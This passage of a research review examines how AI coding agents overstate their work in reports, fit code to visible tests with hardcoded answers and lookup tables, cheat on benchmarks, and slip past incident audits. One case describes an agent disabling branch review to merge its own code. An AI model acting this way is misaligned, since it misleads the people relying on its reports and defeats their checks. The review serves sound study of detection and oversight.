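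The rate of incomplete reviews is probably higher here than in everyday use. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Selective reading can be sensible, so the disclosure figures are more informative. Those figures may be too low, because the one-line rule misses some overclaims. One GPT-5.6-sol run counts as complete although the agent said it had read all 240 proofs and had received only 57% of their lines.

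### Reports in real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for real users. Each report came from a separate session in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They labeled a claim unfaithful if the session log contradicted it or if it went further than the log could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

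This rate is not comparable with the OverclaimBench figures because it covers all kinds of claims about the work, including explanations of why something failed, and the sample includes reports on tasks that the agent completed. Some claims could not be resolved from the available records, which may have lowered the count. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

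To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. The shares for the types total more than 100% because a few claims belong to more than one.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project. |
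| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new version healthy because of a check on the old one. |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the place where the user needed them. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Such overstatements are easy to make because each begins with something that succeeded. Correcting them took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

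All 339 claims came from cases where a user had noticed something wrong, so the set probably underrepresents claims that are hard to check. An earlier analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues has the same limitation, because it identified problems from users' complaints. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent failed its user. That percentage does not measure how many sessions contained a false report.

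Yang, He and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool that gives GPT-6 Astra their list of error types and has it check each claim in a report against the log. They compared it with the same model given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had labeled unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 60% and 79% for the simpler method. Macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed claims and false alarms, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful classes, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simpler method.

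Claims can therefore be checked fairly reliably when the checker has the log. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, though, because the labels could share errors with the detector, as the researchers acknowledge. The detector also sometimes requires too much evidence. It flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterward, even though the command normally creates it.

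### What reports leave out

A report can leave out a serious problem even when every statement in it is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports about what happened during a task. Its method, CTXGAP, uses 37 bug-fixing tasks, each with four stages in which the agent investigates the bug, fixes it, tests the fix and assesses the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracts facts from the log, turns them into questions and tries to answer them twice, once from the agent's reports and once from the full log.

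The model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly with the full log, but only 52.0% with just the reports. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix worked. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for some users instead of logging them out, but a reader could not have learned this from its progress reports.

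Two human annotators found that 55% to 59% of the missing information consisted of facts that the agent mentioned in too little detail to be useful. For example, an agent might say that it had run a test without explaining what the test covered.

A good report has to leave things out, so agents could reasonably close only a small part of the 40.7-point gap between reports and log. When a model used the full log to rewrite the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose by only about 8 points. But some of the missing facts did matter, because the gap was still 36 points on questions that two language models considered relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

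Xu and colleagues did not compare how agents report favorable and unfavorable facts, so the overall gap can't show whether an agent was trained to please a grader or just writes poor summaries. An agent trained to please a grader should report its successes in more detail than its failures, while one that writes poor summaries should be vague about both.

### Whether training is the cause

Greenblatt's explanation is plausible, but the overstated reports could have other causes. These studies measured how finished models behave and did not train any models to find out why. Smyth and colleagues state that testing the effect of training pressure was beyond the scope of their work.

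**Long contexts** could make an agent lose track of what it has read, but length can hardly explain the results on OverclaimBench's security audit, which takes up only 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models tested. The proof task takes up 76% of that window, so all the benchmark's material fits within every proprietary model's context. In one audit run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code and missed all four defects. When asked about their own work, agents in the CTXGAP study answered 93.6% of questions correctly, so they usually still had access to the facts missing from their reports. However, a direct question may help an agent find information that it would not look for when writing a summary.

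**Trust in subagents**, helpers that carry out part of a task and send back their results, could lead an agent to repeat a false claim in good faith. Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest. Without subagents, 342 of 600 reviews were incomplete and 80.7% of those were misleading, so agents also produce misleading reviews when no subagent has misled them. With subagents, only 195 reviews were incomplete, but 93.8% of those were misleading. Delegation therefore made agents less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete, but it reduced misleading reviews overall from 46% of runs to about 31%.

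Carelessness is harder to rule out. In the main experiment, Opus 5 never used subagents and left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete. With an added instruction to do all the work itself, it left only 28 incomplete, so it may have skipped some files because it read the task loosely. In the proof reviews, some agents restated a faulty step in its correct form and then approved it, apparently because they recognized the standard argument and did not check the step as written. They could have sincerely described this as a line-by-line check.

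The little evidence available suggests that agents' inaccurate reports tend to claim more than was done, whereas simple carelessness should sometimes make an agent report less than it did. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to improve existing ones. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and the records did not contradict any report that admitted partial failure. In 13 of 33 cases where a coding agent delivered changes to an existing agent, the modified agent also reported results that its own records contradicted. One modified agent declared its work complete after leaving four of five required kinds of output empty.

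Nine reports are too few to be conclusive, and errors in one direction do not prove that reinforcement learning caused them. A model could also learn to announce success by imitating human writing, since people usually write a report when they have finished something.

There is better evidence that graders reward such announcements. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's explanation carries some weight because it knows how it trained the model, but it is not based on a controlled comparison. The rubric-trained models that learned to certify their own answers also show that training can make unsupported claims of success much more frequent.

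In a similar case, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a language model to predict what a terminal, search engine or other tool would return to an agent. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on rubrics and partly on fixed rules. Yang, He and colleagues report that this simulator learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, or to repeat the grading criteria in them, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. Imitation is an unlikely explanation, because the simulator was supposed to copy the output of real tools. But the simulator was not reporting on its own work, and the case shows only that training against a grader can produce this kind of language, not that it produced the overclaims in OverclaimBench.

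Persuasive language does not always convince a judge. Yang, He and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge preferred fixed, persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task in less than 1% of comparisons. Confident language may help mainly when some of the work has been done, as it had been in many of the real coding sessions.

Changing the reward has not clearly solved the problem either. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one, but OpenAI may also have changed other parts of its training.

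Training could produce overclaims without ever rewarding one. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports, a habit of finishing the work earns the same reward as a habit of saying that it is finished. The difference would show only later, on longer tasks, when the model could say it had finished work that it hadn't. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, alongside graders that reward convincing but false reports.

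Training pressure is the most likely explanation for a large part of the overclaiming, but the evidence for this is indirect. To test the grader's role, Yang, He and colleagues propose comparing the scores for an overstated report, an accurate one and an excessively cautious one, all describing identical work. The task score should be the same for all three, so any extra credit for the overstated report would directly measure how much the grader rewards overclaiming. To show that this reward changes behavior, researchers would also need to train two copies of the same model, one with a grader that checks the log and one with a grader that reads only the report.

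## Partial hardcoding and code fitted to the visible tests

A test suite scores only the code, so an overclaim in the report doesn't raise the score. But an agent that can read the tests can write code that fits them closely and the task only loosely.

### From a working function to a table of answers

An invented example shows the range. A shop wants a function that totals an order. It should add up the prices, take off 10 if the customer has a coupon (without going below zero), and then take 20% off the remainder if the customer is a member. The agent can see four tests:

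- Prices of 30 and 20 give 50.
- The same prices with a coupon give 40.
- The same prices with membership give 40.
- A price of 5 with a coupon gives 0.

The developer keeps six more tests hidden. They cover an order of 100 with no discount, 80 with a coupon, 100 with membership, 7 with a coupon, and orders of 110 and 60 with both discounts.

A general solution follows the description:

```
total = sum(prices)
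if coupon: total = max(total - 10, 0)
if member: total = total * 0.8
return total
```

Another version forgets the rule about zero, fails the test with a price of 5, and gets a special case for that input:

```
total = sum(prices)
if coupon and total == 5: return 0
if coupon: total = total - 10
if member: total = total * 0.8
return total
```

An agent might also handle each discount separately, so that each works only in isolation:

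```
if coupon: return max(sum(prices) - 10, 0)
if member: return sum(prices) * 0.8
return sum(prices)
```

At the far end, the function calculates nothing:

```
answers = table of the four visible orders and their totals
return answers[prices, coupon, member]
```

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 points |
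| Special case | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 17 points |
| Isolated features | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 33 points |
| Lookup table | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 100 points |

A grader that runs only the visible tests gives all four versions full marks. The hidden tests separate them, but code that looks more suspicious doesn't always fail more tests. The version that checks for a total of exactly 5 fails only one hidden test, even though that check makes sense only to someone who has read the tests. The version with isolated features fails two, and it could be a beginner's mistake.

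Real code is usually harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting" among the ways coding agents game their rewards. In its example, an agent working on a library called Carbon added a branch that checked whether a certain setting had a custom value, because a visible test used one. The paper concludes only that the patch may fail in other cases.

### The held-out gap in large programs

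Zhao and colleagues used SpecBench to measure the same difference, the held-out gap (visible pass rate − hidden pass rate), in much larger programs. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The written specification already requires such combinations, and the researchers' own program for each task passes both suites.

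Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using models that have since been superseded. In each run, the agent wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised, while a separate search program decided which version to develop further. Nearly every combination of agent and search method came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Under all three search methods, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

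Larger programs had larger gaps. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, so neither number describes a typical run. The R² is 0.21, so code size explains about a fifth of the variation. The pattern is clearer in the worst gaps, which were 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

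The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew as it went on. An earlier experiment by the same group found a stronger effect when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden one was the speed of a full training run that used it. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

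Search can worsen overfitting to the visible tests. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later delivered a 2,900-line lookup table as a "compiler", having filled the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it had the higher visible score. No training took place, so selection alone was enough to discard the better program.

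Such deliberate exploits were rare. Features that worked only in isolation were the most common problem. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate.

They also added visible tests that combined features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though this task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Missing tests can explain some failures, but on other tasks the agents apparently could not combine the features even when a visible test covered the combination.

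### Whether a gap is evidence of gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. They reason that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both suites. That is true of a perfect program, but an honest programmer's imperfect program can also produce a gap. If each feature has an independent 90% chance of working, tests of single features will pass 90% of the time, and tests that need three features will pass 73% of the time (0.9³). The gap is 17 points even if the programmer never saw a test.

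One of the paper's cases supports this objection. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Its code could not have been fitted to SpecBench's visible tests, because they weren't used to develop it. Nearly all of its failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite used to develop it contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that software can fail on cases its test suite leaves out, but this is a much weaker claim than that the model gamed the tests.

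Their results on model ability are just as ambiguous. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had larger gaps, although they scored almost the same as stronger models on the visible tests. Weaker models may take more shortcuts, or they may implement individual features correctly but fail to combine them. Both explanations also predict larger gaps on longer programs.

Software researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote much code. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), they had long used "overfitting patch" to mean an automatic repair that passes every available test but is still wrong. The paper cites an analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, that found such patches inflated reported success rates by an average of 6.2 points. The term applies to any such patch, however it was produced.

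Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, explicitly reject the inference from gap to gaming. They point out that ordinary errors can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. They use a conditional hacking rate instead:

conditional hacking rate = programs with confirmed cheating / programs that pass the visible tests

If 40 out of 100 programs pass the visible tests and 10 of those contain hardcoded answers, the hardcoding rate among passing programs is 25%. Dividing by all 100 would give 10%, and a model that failed every test would get 0%, the same as a model that never hardcodes.

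GPT-5-nano, a language model, reads each program along with both sets of tests to confirm cheating. It looks for values copied from the visible tests and for constants that could satisfy only those tests. For example, it should flag a program that was supposed to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the program returned 1 for every input, with a comment that this was to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with a program that added up periods of time but mishandled overlaps. It passed the visible tests because they contained no overlaps, but its method was general, so they class the error as an honest bug.

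They measured the rate before and after training on an arithmetic game in which a model could either solve the problem or rewrite the test. Before reinforcement learning, the models also learned from about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems outside this training, the rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had mostly learned to disable tests in the game, but they hardcoded the answers on HumanEval, so the cheating carried over in a broader form than the specific method they had learned.

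GPT-5-nano's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81). Its larger limitation is that it misses fitted code that looks ordinary. In the shop example, it would probably flag the special case and the lookup table but not the isolated features, even if the agent had separated them only because the tests checked them separately. The conditional rate therefore leaves out such code, while the held-out gap includes failures unrelated to fitting.

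### Comparing models with and without the tests

To isolate the effect of the visible tests, researchers can give a model the same tasks twice, once with those tests and once with only the specification. Suppose that with only the specification, the model passes 70% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones, and that with access to the visible tests, it passes 98% and 55%. The 20-point gap in the specification-only run can't come from fitting, because the model hadn't seen the tests. Access to the tests raised the visible score by 28 points but the hidden score by only 5, so fitting accounts for the other 23 points of the visible gain.

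Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) used a similar design in *Artificial or Just Artful?*. They gave five models 148 hard Python tasks and showed them none, about half or all of the tests. With no tests shown, 15.5–24.4% of first attempts passed the full suite, compared with 29.1–42.6% with half shown and 37.2–54.7% with all shown. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference.

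Much of this improvement may be legitimate, because tests can clarify a vague request. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file", and the models guessed the wrong format for local files until they saw the tests. In another task, however, OpenCoder-8B copied an empty default value from a test, and its program then failed to report missing data as the task required. The researchers observed no overfitting to weak test suites, but their benchmark's tests are unusually thorough. They also did not score the hidden half of the tests separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain from seeing the other half carried over to it.

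*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compares how repairs do on generated tests and on hidden tests. A language model wrote a repair and, separately, a test for each of 449 real bug reports. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the generated test at the first attempt, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the project's own hidden tests. Nobody had revised these repairs to pass the generated test, so this is roughly the failure rate to expect without fitting.

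The model then revised the 220 repairs that had failed, using the generated test as a guide. Another 22 passed it, but 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. One bug concerned how a website displays stored data. The revised code displayed the tested value correctly but showed a blank for data that it couldn't convert. The hidden test expected that data in its original form.

The increase from 21.8% to 63.6% probably exaggerates the effect of fitting, because the revised repairs were for problems the model had already failed to solve. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong. When the researchers told the model only whether its code had passed, without showing it the test, 13 of 18 newly passing repairs still failed the hidden tests. Withholding the visible tests is therefore not a reliable remedy, since an agent can keep changing its code until it passes.

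### Testing just outside the visible inputs

Hardcoded programs should fail on inputs very close to the visible ones. In the shop example, a developer could change the price of 30 to 31 and the price of 5 to 6. The lookup table fails all four modified tests, and the version with the special case fails the one with a price of 6. The general solution passes all four, as does the version with isolated features, because its weakness is in combinations. The modified tests are no harder than the originals, so lack of skill poorly explains why a program passes the originals but fails the modified ones.

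Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied this idea to logic puzzles. A model receives descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must write a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker confirms only that the rule gives the right direction for each train, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. The stricter checker gives every train and car a new name and reruns the same answer. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails.

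GPT-5-mini produced 0 such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list so that it looked like a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it has one of several named cars. Older models such as GPT-4o, which were not trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, produced none. The renaming test gives stronger evidence of fitting than a SpecBench gap, because renaming the trains doesn't change the difficulty, but it detects only answers that depend on the names.

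### Following the gap through training

If training teaches a model to fit its answers to the grader, the gap between its scores on the ordinary and stricter checkers should grow as training continues. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. The gap appeared partway through training and kept widening for the model trained with the ordinary checker, but stayed near zero for the other.

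*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) made a similar comparison on short Python problems and found no growth in programs that passed the original tests but failed additional ones. Zhang registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about 105 additional tests. Each version ran five times for 400 steps. Among the programs that passed the original tests and earned a reward, 14.5% failed the additional tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On new problems, the model trained on the additional tests did 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

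Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that only about 48% were clearly wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so even a careful hidden test suite can inflate the gap. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output.

The share of passing programs that are wrong could stay flat because a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. Under the reweighting formula, training therefore multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If 15% of the passing programs for a problem are wrong before training, 15% will be wrong afterward. Wrong programs still contribute to the gain. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, the share of all programs that pass but are wrong rises from 6% to 9%, which accounts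 for 3 of the 20 points gained.

The logic puzzles probably gave a different result because listing the trains works even when the model can't find the rule. Training favors the list because it earns a reward on hard puzzles where an honest attempt fails. Zhang's small models seem to have had no comparable shortcut, and he does not extend his result to larger models or longer training. The SpecBench compiler task offered one, since the lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and the genuine compiler only 53%. Training on the visible pass rate would have reinforced the table, but Zhao and colleagues only tested finished models.

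## Why counting incidents misses most of it

The SpecBench "compiler" is visibly a lookup table, so any list of cheating cases would include it. The database whose features worked separately but failed together probably wouldn't be listed, even if the visible tests had shaped it. Most published evidence on reward hacking concerns cases like the compiler. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Most are identifiable acts. For example, agents tried to steal a grading rubric, decoded a benchmark's answer key and, in July 2026, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Only a few cases are drifts across many outputs, such as ChatGPT mentioning goblins too often.

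Cases like these prove that models cheat but don't show how often, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against reading them as estimates of prevalence. Researchers measure frequency with an incident audit, which classifies each episode as exploit or no exploit and reports the share that are exploits. Even an accurate audit can leave out most of the unearned reward.

### An audit of 1,000 episodes

Suppose that developers have trained an agent and want to audit 1,000 of its episodes, each scored from 0 to 1. Ten episodes contain an exploit that earns 0.5 in unearned reward, for a total of 5 units. All 1,000, including those ten, also gain 0.03 from small habits such as firm wording and unneeded caveats, for a total of 30. The audit has five steps:

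1. The auditor collects the logs. They contain all 35 units, but they all come from the trained agent, so they don't show how it behaved before training.
2. A language model reads each log and flags 40 as suspicious: the ten exploits and 30 others that look odd. The small habits give it no reason to flag one log over another, because every log has them.
3. A person adjudicates the 40 flagged logs. The ten exploits are clear. The other 30 contain a vague claim or a needless caveat, which honest work also contains, so the reviewer clears them.
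4. The auditor counts ten exploits in 1,000 episodes and reports a rate of 1%.
5. The developers patch the flaw that made the exploits possible, and the next audit reports a rate of 0%.

Every ruling in the audit was correct, but the audit missed 30 of the 35 units of unearned reward (86%). After the patch, the incident rate fell to zero, but unearned reward fell by only 14%.

These proportions depend on the assumed numbers. If the small habits were worth 0.005 per episode instead of 0.03, they would add up to 5 units, the same as the exploits. If they were worth less than that, the audit would find most of the unearned reward. The example shows how much unearned reward an audit could miss when the incident rate is low, but it is not an estimate of how much real audits miss.

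### Two audits and their rules

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 trials in total. The agents could see some test cases while they worked, but hidden cases determined their scores.

The researchers counted a trial as an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands themselves showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering. Examples include editing the program that collects the agent's work, searching for the random seeds behind the hidden answers, and returning stored answers by part name. Failed and reverted attempts also counted. A model's stated reasoning could support a ruling but was never required, because models differ in how much reasoning they reveal and requiring it would be less fair to those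 that reveal more. Language models read every trial, and people checked each counted finding.

The audit found attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Eight had earned some reward, which the researchers set to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points out of 100 and did not change the ranking. Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, such as taking measurements with an edited copy of a checker, and recorded ambiguous specification gaming and false claims of success separately. The 1.3% therefore measures only deliberate attempts.

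In the same paper, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, across the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference was 35 points. If the visible cases had decided the ranking, Argon would have come fifth instead of eighth.

Grader-pleasing can't account for all of the difference between visible and hidden scores. Some hidden cases deliberately tested new conditions, and the average difference was 12 points after excluding the two tasks whose practice data came from a different setting. Cole and colleagues mention training on visible tests as one possible cause, but they call this speculative and did not test it. Even so, removing the rewards from every counted exploit changed the scores far less than switching from visible to hidden cases did.

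Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, used a graded rule. Agents had an hour to repair a broken live application, in 3,000 trials across 20 tasks, and fixed checks decided whether each repair passed. Separately, GPT-6 Astra read the trials and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The researchers divided the results into three tiers:

- A score of at least 0.3 indicates an attempt. This tier includes probing for solution files and other questionable actions, most of which did not affect the outcome.
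- A score of at least 0.85 indicates an exploit, such as intentionally substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair.
- A successful exploit is a trial that reaches 0.85 and also passes the checks.

These tiers have a sensible purpose, which is to separate snooping from cheating, and cheating from cheating that works. But the counts depend heavily on the judge. The researchers also had three other models score the trials, and all four judges scored 2,272 of them:

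| Judge | Honest | Suspicious | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% |

Depending on the judge, between 15.0% and 68.3% of the same trials receive some kind of flag. Opus 5.5 and Astra chose the same category for only 51.0% of trials, but they ranked the trials in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.854). Much of their disagreement is about how high the scores should be, and fixed cutoffs turn those differences into disagreement about which trials involved cheating. Other pairs agreed less on the order, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.72. Fu and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show which judge is most accurate. Nearly all the missing trials were left out because a judge refused to score them, so the remaining 2,272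 may not be typical.

### Five causes of undercounting

**Requiring a visible purpose** excludes behavior that has an innocent explanation. In OWE-Bench, Argon wrote special shortcuts for the public functions in a task about MicroPython, a small version of the Python language, and the audit counted seven such trials. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of MicroPython and measured speed only on those programs. Cole and colleagues discuss this as a failure to consider unseen cases, and a careless engineer might well do the same.

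Incident-Arena has many more ambiguous cases. On tasks with several faults, agents completed only part of the reference repair in 595 episodes and declared the job complete in 549 of them. Some of these agents may not have known that other faults existed. Incident-Arena also modified one task so that the fault came back about once per second. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. The fixed checks rejected all 11 repairs. A grader that trusted the reports would have rewarded these repairs, and an auditor looking for a dishonest purpose would have found a successful test in the log.

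A severity cutoff discards every episode that scores below it. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and training raises every episode's suspicion score from 0.10 to 0.20. The average score doubles, but the incident count stays at zero.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Transluce reported severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and the judge had to treat anything unknown as not severe. In one session, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page without logging in. Transluce classified this as overselling but not as severe, so it isn't included in the 1.8%.

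Yang, He and colleagues counted every unfaithful claim, however minor, and found at least one in 37% of their reports from SWE-chat, which Transluce also used. The two studies examined different samples and defined their targets differently, so the ratio between their results is only a rough guide, but much of the difference probably comes from the severity requirement.

Judging episodes one at a time misses patterns that are visible only when episodes are compared. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 synthetic coding logs, slightly more than half of which contained a reward hack. GPT-5.2, the best detector, had a macro-F1 of 45% when it judged each log separately and 63% when it compared logs in groups. Models also had more trouble with hacks they could recognize only by understanding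 what the code meant than with hacks visible in its form.

Even the group comparison would have limited use against diffuse habits. Detectors did better when a group contained more honest logs, because they could compare the hacks with those logs. That comparison is impossible if every log in a group has the same habit. The benchmark also probably contains too few ambiguous cases, because the engineers who checked the logs rejected about 19% of them, and did so at a higher rate in the subjective categories.

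**Without an untrained baseline**, auditors cannot tell what training changed. OWE-Bench and Incident-Arena both tested finished commercial models, and outside researchers rarely have access to earlier versions. A habit that appears in every answer can look like the model's normal style. OpenAI could tell that the goblins were a new habit because it could compare word counts from before and after a launch. Even with a baseline, an auditor may need hundreds of answers to detect a small shift in one feature.

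Auditors who share the grader's blind spots will approve what it rewarded. Greenblatt's AI reviewers, for example, often accepted the working agent's write-up. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical questions, where the reference panel usually preferred the trained model's answers when judging with the rubric, but the original model's when judging without it. An auditor who used the training rubric would have reported an improvement.

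Checking the auditor's work doesn't necessarily solve this, because the checks often cover only the cases the auditor flagged. In OWE-Bench, people reviewed the findings that counted as exploits. In the Transluce study, a second model argued for an innocent interpretation of each case that the first had called severe, and could overturn that judgment. These procedures remove false positives but don't recover cases that the auditor considered normal.

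### How much one ruling can change

Researchers who use episodes to measure ability also have to decide how to score the ones that contain cheating. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

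METR usually scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

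The rule matters so much because each ruling decides the whole result of an attempt, with no partial penalty for a solution that is mostly sound but somewhat fitted to the checks. An agent that fits its code to visible tests without breaking any rule, and then passes, gets full credit under all three methods. Even the lowest estimate therefore corrects only for behavior that METR detected and classified as cheating. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

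### What incident audits do well

Strict rules protect honest work from false accusations. Suppose the auditor in the 1,000-episode example used a looser rule that caught all ten exploits but also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 990 episodes. That would add about 50 false accusations, so five out of six findings would be wrong. A developer who penalized them all in training would mostly punish ordinary work. Cole and colleagues also needed a defensible rule because they set scores to zero based on their findings.

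Incidents also lead to specific repairs. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. The researchers traced this to a badly built task that lacked required submission criteria. Knowing that the average episode contains 0.03 of unearned reward would not have led them to that flaw.

The most important argument for these audits is that the amount of unearned reward a behavior gets doesn't measure the harm it does. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own unreviewed code, which deployed automatically, and then restored the requirement. That is worse than any number of unnecessary caveats, and the attack on Hugging Face was far worse. An auditor with limited time is right to look for such acts first, but a low incident rate isn't evidence that the reward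 is sound.

### After the patch

Patching exploits should increase the diffuse share of the remaining unearned reward. In the 1,000-episode example, that share rises from 86% to 100%, although the small habits haven't changed. A stronger hypothesis is that patching makes the habits grow, because the exploit no longer earns reward during training.

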